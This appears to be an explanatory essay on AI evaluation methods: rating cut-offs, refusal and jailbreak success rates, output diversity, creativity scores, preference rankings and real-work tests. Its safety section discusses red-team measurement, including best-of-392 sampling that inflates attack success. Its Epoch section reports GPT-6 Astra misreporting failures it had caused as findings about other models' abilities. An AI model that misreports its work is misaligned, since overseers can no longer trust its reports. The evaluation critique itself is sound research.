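Evaluators sometimes collect graded ratings and then discard most of the detail. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning documents into training questions. The researchers used it and three older methods to train a small Llama model, then tested each version on 250 questions per dataset. GPT-5 rated each answer as strong, adequate or weak on factual accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. Their "Binary Accuracy" metric counted an answer as correct if its factual accuracy was strong and its completeness was at least adequate.

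This table shows their results on questions about European cities, with the smaller of two amounts of training data. The ratings appear to run from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong).

| Training data | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Binary Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.25 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.85 | 4.2% |
| EntiGraph | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.88 | 0.8% |
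| InstructLab | 1.75 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 3.00 | 26.6% |
| EmbGen | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.53 | 2.83 | 26.6% |

The model trained with EntiGraph has higher average ratings than the original model on all four qualities, but a much lower Binary Accuracy. This can happen because of the cut-off: moving an answer from weak to adequate raises the average but doesn't change Binary Accuracy. Suppose that, on factual accuracy, 4 of every 100 answers from the original model are strong, 17 are adequate and 79 are weak, which gives an average of 1.25. If the EntiGraph model has 1 strong answer, 37 adequate ones and 62 weak ones, its average is 1.39.

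Lenin and colleagues have a good reason for combining the ratings, because separate averages can't show whether the same answers were both accurate and complete. On the most varied set of documents, with more training data, EntiGraph had the highest factual accuracy (1.46) but the lowest completeness (1.08), probably because its model often answered only part of a question. A user who needs a full answer would be right to prefer a combined measure. But if the combined measure is reported as "accuracy", a reader may not realise that it includes completeness and ignores every rating below "strong".

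The headline result on those documents is that EmbGen improved Binary Accuracy by 88.9 per cent over the best older method, which means 17 correct answers out of 250 instead of 9. Lenin and colleagues had picked the best of six versions of EmbGen by its Binary Accuracy on the test itself. The default version got 9 right, the same as the older method. When so few answers pass the cut-off, a handful can decide which method looks better, and the ratings of the other 230 or so have no influence.

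### Refusal as a classification

Safety evaluation also reduces free text to a binary label. Evaluators give a model requests it should decline and sort its replies into "refused" and "complied", or "harmless" and "harmful". The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit prohibited behaviour that succeed, as judged by a grader.

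Refusing is right when a request is dangerous and wrong when it is harmless, so a refusal rate means little unless we know what the requests were. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. If "refuse" is the positive label, its recall is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80, but neither figure can be worked out from the overall refusal rate of 55 per cent. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0 but would be useless. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore records how much each defence reduces usefulness as well as how well it resists attacks.

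The two rates don't have to add up to 100 per cent either, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. Here are 100 invented replies to harmful requests, counted under three rules.

| Reply | Number | No refusal phrase | Any prohibited content | Full, usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 60 | | | |
| Agrees, but gives nothing useful | 15 | Success | | |
| Refuses, then gives part of the answer | 10 | | Success | |
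| Complies fully | 15 | Success | Success | Success |
| **Attack success rate** | | 30% | 25% | 15% |

Which of these rules is right depends on the evaluator's concern. Someone concerned about a model's tone might care about the 15 empty promises, while someone concerned about actual harm would want to know whether the partial answers contained the important part. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that studies seldom define what counts as success and that most treat safety as refusal. In one study it discusses, the automatic grader even marked replies as harmful when they contained only a marker for unknown or finished text.

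### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate meaningfully comparable quantities, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity. They liken failures of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another.

Attack success rates are often not comparable because the number of attempts differs. One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its new attack and 31 per cent for an older one. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request for the new attack and selected the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one reply for the older attack. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 per cent. The same arithmetic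 applies to pass@k for computer programs, where k has to be the same for every model.

Two models with the same harmful-reply rate on single attempts can differ greatly over repeated attempts. With a single-attempt rate of 20 per cent, one model might always give a harmful reply to 20 of 100 requests and never to the other 80, while another might give a harmful reply to each request 20 per cent of the time. If evaluators allow 50 attempts per request, the first model's rate stays at 20 per cent and the second's rises to almost 100. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the people the evaluator is worried about would try once or many times.

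The choice of requests matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found several that no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would prohibit, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The study that used this set reported success rates above 80 per cent in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those rates are weak evidence of how safe the models are, because answering an acceptable question is not a safety failure.

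Graders can also make different mistakes on different models, as the earlier comparison of judges showed. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

### What surveys of safety evaluation cover

Surveys treat safety as a separate subject. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) makes it one of three main groups, alongside capability and alignment. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) organises safety evaluation by why, what, where and how to evaluate, extending the scheme Chang and colleagues used for the whole field. Its topics include toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and truthfulness. It contrasts general evaluation, which measures accuracy and fluency, with safety evaluation, which must also consider social effects and context.

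Labels are still needed despite that difference in purpose. The toxicity work that Liu and colleagues describe is largely about classifiers and their failures. ToxiGen, which introduces a dataset of subtle hate speech, reports that existing detectors relied too much on mentions of minority groups, so they missed veiled abuse and flagged harmless sentences. Detectors trained on older datasets also performed poorly on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. If a detector relies on mentions of minority groups, the toxicity rate calculated with it could fall because a model mentions those groups less often, even if its replies are no less toxic.

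*Through the Lens of Core Competency* (2023) warned that safety judgements lacked validity, partly because perceptions of safety are subjective. Three years later, Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that developers of leading models consistently apply. Organisations use different graders, numbers of attempts and assumptions about the attacker, so the survey doesn't average its studies' results. It also advises against merging capability, resistance to attack and openness about governance into one safety score.

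*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that critics such as Chouldechova and colleagues don't quantify how much evidence is missing or which gaps more data would close. The effect of sample size is easier to quantify. If an evaluator makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, since at that rate the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 0.05. With 1,000 failed attempts, the limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. But if the test consists of questions about subscriptions and dating apps, a larger sample makes the estimate for those questions more precise while adding very little evidence about dangerous ones.

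## Tasks with many good answers

Suppose ten thousand people ask a chatbot for a bedtime story about a lighthouse. One model tells all of them the same good story, while another tells each a different story that is just as good. If a grader gives every story 8 out of 10, both models average 8. A better grader wouldn't help, because an average of separate scores depends only on how good each story is, not on how much the stories differ from one another.

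Everyone who asks a factual question, such as what the capital of Canada is, should get the same answer. Sameness becomes a problem when someone asks for ten product names and gets one idea in ten wordings, or when a teacher receives thirty similar essays.

### Measures on sets of outputs

One way to measure sameness is to collect many answers to a prompt, turn each into an embedding and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A high average means the answers are similar, but the similarity may be in plot or only in tone of voice.

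Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. A person or a language model sorts the answers by main idea, and the effective number of ideas is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one idea has 80 per cent of the answers and two others have 10 per cent each, the effective number is only 1.9.

Nonsense can look diverse, so an evaluator may prefer to count distinct good answers. If a model writes ten stories, and three are incoherent while the other seven share two plots, it has two distinct good answers, whereas a model that writes the same good story ten times has only one.

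Precision and recall can also compare the distribution of a model's texts with that of human texts. Precision is then the share of the model's texts that resemble at least one human text, and recall is the share of human texts that resemble at least one of the model's. Suppose 100 people write a metaphor for time, and 40 compare it to a river, 30 to a thief, 20 to a teacher and 10 to other things. A model writes 95 river metaphors and 5 that make no sense. If two metaphors count as similar when they make the same comparison, the model's precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.40. In practice, two texts usually count as similar if their embeddings are close together.

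This kind of recall uses a sample of human answers, so it doesn't need a list of every good answer. But a good idea that none of the 100 people had would lower the model's precision, and copying a common human mistake would raise both precision and recall.

### Sameness within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. In their main experiment, 25 models answered the same 100 of these requests 50 times each. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

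Those similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers that express different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers shared by the first team. To find answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, they used one method based on embeddings and another based on labels from a language model.

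| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same prompt, as measured in *Artificial Hivemind* | (not given) | 61.2% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p, a token-sampling method meant to increase variety. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, a language and often a length, so their similarity score is about 0.7 even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. These shared features don't explain all of the similarity, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

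The critics also dispute the study's best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the models' metaphors about time in two dimensions, they saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model label the comparison in each. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, alongside many rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent.

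One comparison appeared in 80 or 90 per cent of the answers, so there were not two groups of similar importance. That is hardly better for anyone worried about sameness. The choice of topic matters, though, because time produced some of the least varied metaphors among the twelve topics the critics tried.

Neither team has a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand human writers might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but dropped the data because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording its critics quote. It calls the comparison between different prompts only a reference for the scale and presents better training as one part of a remedy.

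Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. When the prompt told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, that share fell to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the study did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

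### Creativity as novelty times quality

Many researchers define creativity as novelty combined with quality. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two, so an answer scores well only if it has both. An answer with novelty 0.9 and quality 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with 0.6 on each scores 0.36.

They measured novelty as the share of a text's four-word sequences that never occur in the Pile, a huge text collection from 2020. They scored quality with exact match on questions with known answers and with a reward model on writing. They tested 26 openly available models on 15 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with the public's creative-writing ranking on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

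The items within a benchmark were sorted into five groups by how unusual the prompts and answers were, and the models were ranked separately on each group. The table gives Kendall's τ between each of these rankings and the public's ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| Group of items | Creative-writing prompts | GPQA-Diamond science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most ordinary) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
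| 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 (most unusual) | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Unusual items predicted the public's ranking better, though even the best agreement was modest. Science questions with one right answer predicted it nearly as well as creative-writing prompts did. General ability probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues report that the creative-writing ranking closely follows the overall ranking of models, and they don't claim to have separated creativity from ability.

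They also used four smaller models to test methods meant to make models more creative. Several of these methods change the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The last column is the product of the two averages, which only approximates the creativity score because the study multiplies the two values for each item.

| Method | Average quality | Average novelty | Product |
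|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Min-p | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Temperature × 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Temperature × 2 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Convergent-divergent prompting | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Doubling the temperature produced the most novel text in the table, but also by far the worst. Counting word sequences doesn't distinguish new ideas from garbled sentences, and the paper acknowledges that it misses new ideas expressed in plain words.

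A creativity score that rates each answer separately still misses repetition across answers, as with the lighthouse story. "Time is a pickpocket" may seem original to someone who reads it once, but a pickpocket or similar thief appeared in 123 of the 750 metaphors that Schaeffer's team collected. To notice this, an evaluator has to compare a model's answers with one another as well as with older text.

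### Choosing between two answers

Raters often find it easier to say which of two stories they prefer than to give either one a mark. An evaluator can show them pairs of answers from different models and turn their choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model i a strength πᵢ. The probability that people prefer its answer to model j's is then

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

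Software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, A's strength is 3 times B's. If B beats C in 60 of 100, B's strength is 1.5 times C's. A's strength is therefore 4.5 times C's, and the method predicts that A would beat C in 82 per cent of comparisons (4.5 / 5.5), even if nobody has compared the two. Elo ratings, which chess players also use, express the same ratios as differences of 400 × log₁₀(πᵢ / πⱼ) points, so A leads B by 191 points.

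The method assumes that one number per model can explain everyone's choices. Suppose 60 per cent of readers always prefer A's funny stories and 40 per cent always prefer B's serious ones. A gets the higher rating, although B is better for 40 per cent of readers. Real raters disagree a great deal. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the raters split almost evenly across the options. They also found that language models used as judges agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were close in quality. Some of that drop was expected, because any two sets of scores correlate less when the differences are small.

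Raters' preferences also don't reflect errors that the raters fail to notice. Suppose one of two answers about a tax deadline is better written but gives the wrong date. If 30 per cent of raters spot the mistake and choose the other answer, and 80 per cent of the rest choose the better-written one, the wrong answer wins 56 per cent of the votes. More votes from similar people would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct the result. The risk is greatest for long professional documents. Even the specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* missed many planted errors.

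A rating also doesn't show whether an answer is good enough to use, because the answer that wins every comparison may only be the best of a poor group. It can't show whether many answers are alike either, since each rater sees only one pair at a time.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI measured models against the fixed standard it applies to its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models received 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. The score is the share of rubric items that the work meets, and 100 per cent means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

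Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that an exact check of its arithmetic might have missed. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced a chart with too much information.

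The November round tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent when graded by hand. These two models share the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a reader of the index would have expected similar results.

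On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to replace the human graders with the same models. The models did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

Even a score of 82 per cent doesn't mean that 82 per cent of the work is ready to use, because failures add up, as with FrontierCode's blockers. If a rubric has ten independent items, a model that meets each with a probability of 0.82 meets all ten only 14 per cent of the time. At 0.65, it does so about 1 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every October output if an employee had submitted it.

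The study's results also call for caution. A few unusual tasks can move an average over such a small set, and other people may judge charts differently from Epoch. Epoch also removed a simple charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them makes it more likely that no model passes any of those left, so "none met the standard" is a finding about work Epoch still finds hard to automate.

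*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), another test of professional work, instead ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence that models with equal benchmark totals can differ in their usefulness to one employer, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

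### When people use the model

In Epoch's study the model works alone, but many people ask models for advice and then make their own decisions. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations in a controlled study. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems, ten in all, and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source.

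| | Models alone, average | People using the models | 
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion from the model. A test question states all the relevant facts and ends with the model's answer, so neither failure can affect the score. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a better score on medical exam questions wouldn't show whether they are.

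### The case that benchmarks track broad ability

Defenders of benchmarks can cite the same kinds of evidence. One of the top two models on Epoch's index also did best on Epoch's own work. Public votes on creative writing, which use no answer key, largely follow the overall ranking of models.

Paid freelance work shows a similar trend. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, according to The Decoder, a news site. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the benchmark's release to 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The older Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent. Models have improved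 here as they have on ordinary benchmarks, but the best one still fails about five projects in six, which is far from the level that many exam scores suggest.

Better models can also help their users more. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, but it comes from one task with an easily measured result, the program's running time. In the medical study, by contrast, users couldn't easily tell whether they were making progress.

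These results support using benchmarks to tell a much stronger model from a much weaker one, but they give less support to using a total score to choose between two close rivals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a company that chose a model for programming by its total score would have picked the one with the lower software score.
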